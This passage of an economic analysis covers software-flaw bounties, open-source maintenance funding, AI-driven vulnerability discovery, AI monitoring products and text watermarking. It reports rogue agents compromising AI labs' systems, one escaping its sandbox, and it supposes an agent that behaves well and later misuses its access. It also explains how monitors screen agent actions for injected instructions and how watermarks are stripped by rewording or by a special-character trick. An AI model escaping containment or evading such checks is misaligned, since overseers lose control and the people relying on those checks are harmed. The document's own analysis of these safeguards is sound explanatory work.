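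Defenders also withhold information from one another. Banks hire specialist companies to remove websites that impersonate them, and most of those companies treat their lists of fake sites as a competitive advantage. Moore and Richard Clayton compared the lists over six months. According to Moore and Anderson, the companies remained unaware of up to 40% of the fake sites they were responsible for removing, although others knew about them.

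Other proposals use prices to show how secure a program is. Stuart Schechter suggested an open market in reports of new flaws. In one version, the maker offers a small reward and keeps raising it until somebody reports a flaw. If the offer reaches £50,000 before anyone claims it, buyers learn that flaws in that program are expensive to find, which would help them avoid insecure programs. Andy Ozment treated the scheme as an auction in which testers compete to sell at the lowest price, since a tester who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to a rival.

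Rainer Böhme proposed contracts that pay out according to whether anyone finds a flaw. Suppose one contract pays £100 if nobody finds a flaw in a program by 31 December, and a second pays £100 if somebody does. If the first trades at £80, traders think there is roughly an 80% chance that nobody will find a flaw by then. The maker could buy the second contract as insurance. A finder could buy it for £20, publish the flaw and collect £100, without having to describe the flaw to a buyer who might steal it. But the finder would profit from publishing the flaw before the maker had a fix, and a dishonest programmer could profit by planting one.

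All these schemes pay people to look for flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that this could do more harm than good. If a program contains a great many flaws, fixing one hardly slows an attacker, and the fix shows attackers where to look on machines that haven't installed it. His argument is weaker if attackers would have found the same flaw anyway. Ozment found that people often rediscovered flaws in FreeBSD, a free operating system, and he and Schechter found that the discovery of new flaws in its unchanged core slowed over six years. Anderson and Moore also cite evidence that publishing flaws made companies fix them faster, although attacks increased.

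### Heartbleed and the cost of maintenance

Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone can read, copy and change its code. Companies build it into their products without paying, and its maintainers, the people who look after it, are often volunteers. When somebody reports a flaw, there may be no company that would lose sales if it went unfixed.

OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts internet connections, had this problem. In April 2014 researchers revealed a flaw in it, known as Heartbleed. One computer could check that another was still connected by sending it a short text and asking for it back. The sender also stated how long the text was, and OpenSSL didn't verify the length. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive about that much of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released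 versions for two years, and the internet company Netcraft estimated that half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, wrote that month that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from contracts, but only one person worked on the code full time, and Marquess thought the project needed at least half a dozen. He blamed the companies and governments that used OpenSSL heavily and took it for granted. Economists would predict this kind of free riding for a public good. Any one of the large technology companies that relied on OpenSSL could easily have paid a few salaries.

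Later that month the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, persuaded about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, to each contribute at least $100,000 a year for three years to a common fund. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. So private companies could solve the free-rider problem themselves, but they did so only after a disaster had shown the harm it was doing them.

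The money seems to have helped. In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), James Walden compared the project before and after the flaw and found more activity, better code and better working practices afterward. He had no comparison project, so he couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the sudden attention. He also warned against judging a program by its number of known flaws, since the number may be low because nobody is looking for them.

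Germany has since paid for maintenance with public money. Its economics ministry set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, which became the Sovereign Tech Agency two years later. By then it had put more than €20 million into about 60 open-source technologies. It committed €1 million to GNOME, which provides the desktop on many Linux computers, and about €690,000 each to the file-sharing program Samba and the operating system FreeBSD. It has also sponsored bounties that, unusually, pay for fixes as well as reports of flaws.

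These amounts don't show how much of the work would have happened without the funding. Companies such as Red Hat already employ people who work on GNOME, and might have paid for some of the same improvements eventually. The funding is more likely to have made a difference for old, dull components that no company considers its own. A good evaluation would compare funded projects with similar ones that the agency turned down, and look at how quickly each repaired serious flaws.

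### What AI did to the supply of flaws

In 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find. Researchers give each publicly recorded flaw an identifying number, called a CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150, according to a separate count. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing".

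The increase includes serious flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026. That was around 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model especially good at finding software flaws.

Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in its October update alone, more than the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, notes that Microsoft credits language models with finding so many, and that the updates are straining its customers' security teams. A rich company can write 1,400 repairs in a month, but each customer still has to install them, and its security team often has to test each one to make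 sure it doesn't break something else.

Most of these flaws will probably never hurt anyone. By mid-October that year, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws, but only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck says attackers use about 1.4% of recorded flaws and that this share has stayed stable. But if it stays stable while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google's analysts, who use a much narrower count, found a smaller rise, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. They suspect attackers are using AI to study repairs and quickly work out how to attack machines that lack them (Greig 2026, *Google*). Rescorla worried about attackers learning from repairs, and AI makes that problem more serious.

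Bounty programmes have struggled because AI also makes it easy to send in reports of flaws that don't exist. Suppose checking a report costs a company £60 and one report in 20 is valid. The company then spends £1,200 on checks per real flaw, before paying any reward. If AI-written reports reduce the valid share to one in 100, checking costs £6,000 per real flaw. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty programme for open-source software. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the pause to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had already split its bounty programme into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

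### Project Glasswing

The best public record of the gap between finding and fixing flaws comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself. It keeps a public ledger that first lists each flaw only as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that they haven't changed.

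By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of them to be real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and released repairs for 629, or about one in eight. In May, figures quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) put the repairs at 97 out of 1,596, or about one in sixteen. The share repaired has since risen, but the number of unrepaired flaws has also grown, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

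VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Its author, Patrick Garrity, compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed and calls this "a staggering failure". He counts 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of only two that attackers have used.

The comparison with 37,966 is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The figure of 217 is also too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that it covers only repairs marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since repaired. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates are cases in which Anthropic found the same flaw twice. Garrity misreads them as a sign that other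 people are finding the flaws first.

His criticism of the burden on maintainers is much stronger. The 94.2% includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. In October Anthropic introduced a free service, OSS Scanner, that sends its models' reports to willing projects without human review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of the 34 reports that Garrity discusses. They rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Curl's code has had years of close scrutiny, so other projects might see better results. Still, curl's maintainers had to read all the reports. Since late October they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what they called an "avalanche".

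Anthropic agrees that human work is the bottleneck. It says it has confirmed many flaws it hasn't yet reported because it lacks the capacity. KIberblick runs a much smaller search, in which people check every flaw before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says 80% now have fixes. Fifteen projects are much easier to look after than 680, but the contrast suggests that checking a report before sending it makes a repair more likely.

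Maintainers are also getting less time to make repairs. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) will give them 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes the details. Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so secrecy protects users for less time. That seems right, and it also weakens the case for governments to hoard flaws. But the shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers who are already overloaded.

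Anthropic supplies repairs with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that it has also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work. Credits are useful if AI can write and test the repairs, but they don't pay a volunteer to decide whether a repair is safe to release.

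Glasswing is therefore evidence against a general shortage of tools for finding flaws. A private company built a very powerful one and gave much of its output away, perhaps partly for publicity. The shortage is in checking reports, writing repairs and getting people to install them. Publicly funding more searches could add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws, so public programmes need to pay for repairs too, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge set out to do.

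### How far AI misbehaviour fits the same market

Bounties work best when the finder can demonstrate a problem and the company can fix it. Google applied this distinction in the bounty programme it set out for its AI products in October 2025. The programme offers up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for attacks such as making an AI assistant unlock somebody's front door. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work based on many users' reports, and asked people to report them through the products. By October 2025, it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws over about two years.

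Other companies have paid people to find misbehaviour in their AI systems. In 2021 Twitter gave a first prize of $3,500 to Bogdan Kulynych, who showed that its system for cropping photographs preferred faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Twitter had already started to abandon automatic cropping, which was simpler than repairing it. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past filters designed to stop its model from answering questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total. Both contests had a clear target, and each sponsor controlled the system that people were testing.

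A bounty is harder to write for a model that occasionally lies to its users than for a software flaw. An attack on a software flaw usually works every time, so one demonstration is enough, and running the same attack after a repair shows whether the repair worked. Suppose a model lies in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After the developer retrains the model, the tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a lie to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Retraining might also have made the model worse at something nobody thought to test.

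It may also be unclear who should pay. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the cause could be the model, the company's instructions or another program the agent was using. Each party has a reason to blame the others, and a bounty from any one of them covers only part of the system.

The problem is worse for models that anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but can't withdraw the old one. People at risk from a flaw in ordinary software usually want the repair, even if they are slow to install it, but somebody who wants an AI model to help with a crime would rather keep the unrepaired version.

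## Monitoring products that businesses buy

Companies that can't wait for a developer to fix a model's faults can monitor what the model does in their own systems. Many now pay for tools to do this, which is the best evidence against a general shortage of oversight tools. Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, sells a set of products called Prisma AIRS for testing and monitoring AI systems. On the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora told investors that Prisma AIRS sales had passed $100 million a year within four quarters of general release. None of the company's earlier products had grown as fast. Prisma AIRS had more than 800 customers, so the average customer was paying roughly $125,000 a year.

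That figure probably overstates revenue from monitoring. Palo Alto Networks explains elsewhere that it calculates what the contracts in force on the last day of a quarter would bring in over a year. Some contracts cover several products, and the company decides how much of the revenue belongs to each. Prisma AIRS also includes tools for testing models before use, so monitors account for only part of the $100 million. Prisma AIRS as a whole brings in about 1% of the $9.1 billion a year that the company earns from its newer security products. Still, hundreds of businesses bought these tools within a year.

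### How a monitor handles a request

Suppose a retailer has an AI agent that answers customers' emails and issues refunds. To look up an order or send a file, the agent sends a request to another program, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The programs that answer these requests are called MCP servers. SentinelOne's *A New Chapter for AI and Cybersecurity* describes a monitor that sits between a company's AI applications and more than 13,000 known MCP servers. SentinelOne, another American security company, got the monitor by buying the start-up Prompt Security.

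The retailer's agent tries to send a spreadsheet of customers' names and card numbers to an outside address. The monitor intercepts the request before the file leaves the company and scores it. SentinelOne's product continually updates a risk score for each server. A monitor can also search the text for patterns such as card numbers, or use a second AI model to judge whether the action fits the agent's job.

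The monitor then applies the company's rules. It might allow and log a low-risk request, remove card numbers from a doubtful one and block a dangerous one. Some companies have a person decide the uncertain cases. The monitor also checks what the server returns, because a document or web page can contain instructions that mislead the agent.

SentinelOne says the product works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and with models that customers run on their own computers. A customer can therefore change models without replacing the monitoring product.

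### What false alarms cost

Suppose the retailer's agents take a million actions a month, and 100 of those would each cost the retailer $500. A monitor catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions. It prevents $45,000 of losses but raises about 1,000 false alarms. If checking an alarm takes a person five minutes, at $60 an hour, checking all the month's alarms, correct and false, costs about $5,450. A subscription at the average Prisma AIRS price adds about $10,400. The retailer is roughly $29,000 a month better off.

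If the false positive rate were 1%, the same monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Checking them would occupy five people full time and cost about $50,000, which is more than the monitor saves, so the retailer would be better off without it even if it were free. The retailer could set the monitor to flag only the most suspicious actions, but the monitor would then catch fewer of the harmful ones.

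Now suppose each harmful action also costs the retailer's customers $500 that they can't recover. Even at the 1% rate, the monitor would prevent $90,000 of harm for a total cost of about $61,000, but the retailer still wouldn't buy it. A subsidy or a more accurate monitor could make it worth buying. Vendors have a good reason to do the research on reducing false alarms themselves, since it would increase their sales.

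### Where the private money has gone

Larger security companies have paid a lot for firms that make these tools. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported in its annual filing that it bought Protect AI for $634.5 million in July 2025. SentinelOne (2026) reported paying $160.2 million for Prompt Security that September.

Press estimates of acquisition prices can be far from the prices in filings. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited a newspaper report that the deal was worth $250 million to $300 million. Part of the difference may be shares promised to staff who stay, which accountants treat as future pay. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's staff $79.4 million in such awards on top of the purchase price.

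Investors have also put money into younger firms. The table lists some of the main deals of 2025 and 2026.

| Firm | What it does | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Secures AI models and applications | Palo Alto Networks bought it, July 2025 | $634.5 million (filing) |
| Prompt Security | Monitors staff's and agents' use of AI | SentinelOne bought it, September 2025 | $160.2 million (filing) |
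| CalypsoAI | Tests and filters AI models | F5 bought it, September 2025 | $180 million (company announcement) |
| Koi | Controls software and AI agents on staff computers | Palo Alto Networks bought it, April 2026 | About $400 million (press report) |
| Promptfoo | Tests AI applications | OpenAI announced purchase, March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Noma Security | Secures AI agents | Funding round, July 2025 | $100 million |
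| Irregular | Tests advanced models for security risks | Funding, September 2025 | $80 million |
| Goodfire | Studies how models work internally | Funding rounds, April 2025 and February 2026 | $50 million and $150 million |

The known amounts total about $1.75 billion, with $380 million in new funding and the rest in purchases. The Koi figure, from SiliconANGLE (2026), is the least certain, and only part of Koi's business concerns AI. A full list would be longer. Kovacs reports that the trade publication SecurityWeek tracked 426 security deals in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

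These sums are very small compared with total investment in AI. Worldwide corporate investment in AI was $252.3 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which counts both funding rounds and acquisitions. The 2025 deals in the table total $1.2 billion, about 0.5% of that. Even if the missing deals tripled the total, the share would still be under 2%. But a low share, like low sales, doesn't prove that companies spend too little.

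Most of the purchase money also went to the firms' previous owners rather than into new research. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's existing technology at $70 million and recorded $515.8 million of the price as goodwill, the part a buyer can't assign to particular assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the staff and the expected benefits of combining the two businesses. SentinelOne valued Prompt Security's technology at $20 million and expected it to remain useful for two years, compared with five for the technology of Observo, a data company it bought the same month.

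The buyers therefore seem to have paid mostly for people who can keep making monitors as AI changes. The prospect of such a sale also encourages investors to fund new firms. SiliconANGLE noted that the reported price for Prompt Security was more than ten times what the firm had raised. The price in the filing was lower, but still more than five times what the firm had raised.

### Why companies pay

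A business that buys a monitor is mainly protecting itself from leaks and fraud, and the vendor can cut off anyone who stops paying. Buyers can also judge some of the monitor's quality themselves. A retailer, for example, can put a fake card number in a message and check whether the monitor stops it. Promptfoo helps customers run many such tests, including whether an AI application will leak data or misuse its tools. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reports that Promptfoo began as open-source software. People can try and inspect such software before paying for anything, which makes a market for lemons less likely.

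A list of 90 blocked actions doesn't show the ten that the monitor missed, or how much damage the 90 would have done. Vendors also have more reason to care about sales than about preventing harm. SentinelOne, for example, gave an executive a share award that depends on the recurring revenue of Prompt Security and Observo. Such awards are ordinary business practice, but a monitor that works poorly can still sell well.

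Demand also varies with the kind of customer. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from a Washington think tank, predicts that businesses and governments will be more cautious buyers than consumers. A consumer who confides in a chatbot can't install a monitor on the provider's computers, and may not know whether the provider has one. The report draws on dozens of interviews, but it describes possible markets and doesn't measure what customers would pay.

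### What no customer pays for

Suppose a recruitment firm's AI agent wrongly rejects good applicants. A monitor that protects the firm's confidential data doesn't help those applicants, who have no say in what the firm buys. The firm may never discover the mistakes, because it doesn't see how the people it turned away would have done. CNAS recommends clearer legal liability for harm from AI, support for AI insurance, and using governments' own purchases to demand safer products.

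Vendors may also share too little test data. Records of the harmful actions that one vendor's monitor catches could help other vendors test and improve theirs, but these records often contain confidential information and give the vendor an advantage over its rivals. Vendors may therefore keep them private, as the companies that remove fake bank websites did with their lists. A few large vendors may waste less of this knowledge than many small ones, because a vendor with 800 customers can learn from all of them, but customers of other vendors still don't benefit.

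Protection against a failure that no customer has experienced is even harder to sell. For example, a future agent might behave well for months and then misuse its access when it takes on a more important job. A business with many ordinary leaks to stop has little reason to pay for research on that possibility.

Private investors fund some research whose main uses may be years away. Goodfire, for example, raised $200 million in two rounds, and Anthropic was among its early investors. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. But its investors need it to sell something eventually, so it has less reason to work on discoveries that everyone could copy. Publicly funded researchers who work on monitoring, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, have more freedom to pursue such discoveries.

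### Monitors that developers build for themselves

AI developers use agents to write code and run experiments, and these agents may have access to valuable computers and data. Arora told investors that rogue agents had compromised systems at several leading AI companies in the summer of 2026. In one case an agent got out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, because nobody had properly restricted its access. Arora sells products meant to prevent this, but developers already know that they could be the first victims of their own agents.

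A developer can also build a better monitor than an outsider in some respects, because it can read reasoning it hides from customers and examine the model's internal workings. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use, in which a second model reads the agents' reasoning and actions and alerts people to anything suspicious.

Much of the cost of monitoring is computing power. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its filters against dangerous requests added nearly 24% to the computing needed to run its model. A year later it described a version that added about 1%. Anthropic gained directly from the saving, so it didn't need a grant to look for one. It also published both methods, which other developers can now copy.

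Like the retailer, a developer may still turn down a monitor that would be worth its cost if other people's losses were counted. It might buy the monitor anyway if it feared for its reputation or expected an accident to lead to strict regulation.

Outsiders can't easily tell which choice a developer has made, because its spending on monitoring may be spread across research, security and computing budgets. CNAS warns that developers' internal use of AI creates risks that are difficult for governments to manage, and proposes requiring companies to report the most severe risks to the government.

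When a developer keeps its monitoring methods private, other developers may repeat its mistakes, and independent researchers can't check its claims. If monitoring is what Varian calls a best-shot problem, the best monitor helps other developers only if they can use it. Some secrecy is justified, since full details could help rivals or make a monitor less effective. But a developer could publish how often its monitor raises false alarms and what kinds of incidents it has caught.

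### When a larger company buys the supplier

OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using Promptfoo's testing tools, and OpenAI planned to build them into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. This could give many more customers access to better tests. But unlike an independent tester, OpenAI has a stake in which developer's model does best. Rival developers and their customers may also be reluctant to let OpenAI see where their systems fail.

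OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source software. Others can still use the released versions, but tests go out of date as models change, and somebody has to write new ones. If OpenAI stopped writing them, users of rival models would have to pay for that work themselves or find volunteers, as users of OpenSSL did.

Security companies have less reason to favour one developer, because they want to sell to everyone who uses AI. They can also spread a product quickly. Arora said that by September 2026 the Koi product had more than 100 customers, 2.5 times as many as when Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed the purchase in April. But after an acquisition, a product that customers could once buy alone may become part of a larger and more expensive package. Palo Alto Networks finished building Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS about three months after buying the firm. When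 it agreed to buy Portkey, which makes a gateway for managing traffic to AI models, Palo Alto Networks said it would continue to serve existing and new Portkey customers.

A general subsidy for companies that sell monitors would therefore risk paying for a lot of work that investors and customers already fund. Public money would probably add more if it went to open-source tests that no developer controls, or to shared records of failures with the confidential details removed.

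## OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

Businesses buy monitors mainly to protect themselves, but a watermark in a chatbot's writing mostly helps other people, such as a teacher checking whether a student wrote an essay. Only the chatbot's developer can add it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT and a detector for it, but had released neither. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

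The detector is 99.9% effective when given enough text, according to OpenAI's internal documents and people familiar with the project. That figure doesn't show how much text is enough, or how often the detector would wrongly flag a person's writing as AI-generated.

Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal on two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. TechSpot and other outlets left out the condition about a rival. That condition suggests that many of these users objected less to watermarks in general than to being the only ones who had them.

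OpenAI gave its reasons for not releasing the watermark in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). OpenAI said the watermark was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but people could easily remove it by translating the text or rewording it with another AI model. It might also stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write, and even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. OpenAI had also prioritised marking images and sound, which it considered riskier.

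### How a statistical watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. A watermark influences that pick. *SynthID-Text Interactive Tool* (Gillham, 2026) describes the best-known published method, the "green list", which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023.

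Before each word, the software combines a secret key with the last few words to produce a number. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. If "matters" is green and "is important" starts with a red word, the model leans towards "matters". The next word gets new lists. A reader notices nothing, but a detector with the key can recreate every list and count the green words. It then calculates

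z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of words, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. In a 200-word essay with half the vocabulary on the green list, we would expect a human writer to use about 100 green words. If the detector finds 130, then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. The chance of a human writer reaching 130 by luck is about one in 75,000.

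A university that accused students only at that level would expect to accuse one innocent student for every 75,000 honest essays. If it lowered the threshold to 117 green words, it would catch more cheats but wrongly flag about 1% of honest essays, or 750 of the 75,000. As with voice detectors, most alarms can still be false if few texts have the watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one document in 1,000 has a watermark and most alarms are false even at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

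Short texts are hard to judge, because a text four times as long gives only twice the score. The method also needs places where more than one word would fit. After "2 + 2 =", for example, a model can't use a green word instead of "4".

Changing a word also removes evidence from the next few words, because each list depends on the words before it. If each list depends on the previous four words, a word counts as evidence only if it and those four are all unchanged. Replacing one word in ten at random then leaves 59% of the evidence and lowers the essay's score from 4.2 to about 2.5. Replacing one in four leaves 24% and a score of 1, which is common in human writing. OpenAI also mentioned a trick in which the user asks ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deletes the characters. This works for the same reason, since deleting the characters changes the text that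 each list depended on.

OpenAI hasn't said exactly how its 2024 watermark worked, and it may not have used green lists. The watermark came out of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's work at the company. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the methods that descend from Aaronson's 2022 proposal change only the source of the randomness. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys could raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half could lower it to 30%. Averaged across all keys, the odds stay even, but a detector with the right key can find the pattern.

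Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's usual probabilities, then picks one through knockout rounds scored with the key. Google compared nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, with and without the watermark, and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested a range of watermarks and judged them unready for use because they made the models' output worse. Google's trial is more relevant to OpenAI's decision because it involved real users and a method that companies later adopted.

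### Who gets accused

OpenAI had already released one detector, a classifier it offered to teachers in January 2023. The classifier used a text's style to estimate whether AI had written it, so it needed no hidden mark. In OpenAI's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if 20 of 100 students had used ChatGPT, it would have flagged about five of them and about seven of the 80 who hadn't. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

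Classifiers can be especially unfair to people writing in a second language. Meyer's *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers* describes a study in which classifiers flagged more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost no essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. This is probably because a smaller vocabulary makes a writer's word choices more predictable. A watermark detector doesn't have this fault because it looks for a pattern that depends on a secret key.

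Non-native speakers still have reason to worry. If a student drafts an essay in Polish and asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole text carries the watermark. The detector would correctly identify Claude's involvement, but a teacher could wrongly conclude that the student hadn't written the essay. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A lower false positive rate wouldn't prevent this mistake, so schools would need rules about what a watermark proves.

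### Why a research grant wouldn't have helped

By 2024 OpenAI had a watermark that worked well on unedited text. The main economic obstacle to using it was the business OpenAI might lose. Suppose two developers each earn £100 million a year from students. If only one marks its text, £20 million of its business moves to the other. If both do, students have no unmarked chatbot to switch to, and each developer loses only £2 million. Schools gain £60 million a year from detecting AI-written essays, but only if both developers mark their text, because cheats would otherwise use the unmarked chatbot.

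It would be best if both developers marked their text. But if one goes first, its revenue falls from £100 million to £80 million. If its rival already marks text, a developer earns £120 million by not marking its own and only £98 million by marking it, so neither will do it voluntarily.

A £10 million research grant changes none of these figures. The government could pay each developer more than £22 million a year to use the watermark, or pass a law with an expected penalty above that amount. The law would be much cheaper for taxpayers. The developers could also agree among themselves to use it, but each would gain £22 million a year by breaking the agreement.

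The survey doesn't show how much business OpenAI would have lost, since people often keep using a product as much as before, even after saying they would use it less. Some of the 30% were probably honest users who feared a false accusation, and protecting them would be a reason beyond sales to withhold the watermark. The four-to-one support for detection is weak evidence of its value, since respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. OpenAI's decision could have been right for society as well as for its business, at least while cheaters could easily switch to another chatbot.

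Voluntary promises had mixed results. In 2023 the White House got several companies, including Google and OpenAI, to commit to mechanisms for telling users when content was AI-generated. Columbia Journalism Review notes that watermarking tools are useful only if companies agree to use them. OpenAI marked images but not text. Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, before the European Union required it, so fear of losing customers doesn't stop every developer from watermarking text.

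### What the law changed

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark text, images, sound and video in a way that machines can read and detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate rule requires visible labels on deepfakes and on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest.

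The European Commission also published a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code is voluntary, but the duty it addresses is mandatory, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Anthropic says about 190 organisations had signed the code by August.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain, which its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents as a response to the AI Act. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the watermark would reach ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in the EU over the following weeks. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked, but businesses anywhere that build on OpenAI's models can switch the watermark on. By early November the EU launch was under way, but TIMEWELL (2026)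 couldn't confirm that OpenAI had finished it.

The technical weaknesses that OpenAI described in 2024 remain. At a target false positive rate of 1%, textGrain's detector catches about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and 95% of those twice as long. It does much worse on mathematics. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan Xiaoli, 2026) reports that in passages of 400 tokens, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%. These results suggest that OpenAI's earlier claim that its watermark survived paraphrasing was optimistic, although the two methods may differ.

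OpenAI therefore adopted a watermark that people can still remove, and made it the default only where the law demanded one. This is strong evidence that the legal duty led OpenAI to adopt it. Better research may have helped by reducing the watermark's effect on the quality of ChatGPT's writing, but private companies paid for much of that research and published a lot of it.

Anthropic responded to the same law differently, announcing in August that it would use a version of Google's SynthID-Text worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that the company had added the watermark to all its current models by early December. Users can't turn it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. People outside the EU therefore benefit from a European rule, though Anthropic says it will keep looking at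 other approaches.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who approves of universal watermarking, thought that watermarking everyone's text cost Anthropic nothing extra, but that leaves out any customers who might switch. Outside the EU, Claude's text now has a watermark and ChatGPT's usually doesn't. OpenAI's survey asked about the same situation with the companies reversed. If Anthropic loses few customers over the watermark, OpenAI's fears were probably exaggerated.

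American law gives developers less reason to mark text. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to put information about origin into AI-generated images, video and sound. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the act doesn't cover text and that there is no federal requirement. In 2025 California delayed the act's start from January to August 2026. OpenAI already did much of what the act requires. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how OpenAI added Google's SynthID to images in May and to sound in July, with a public tool for checking both.

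### Marks that few people can check

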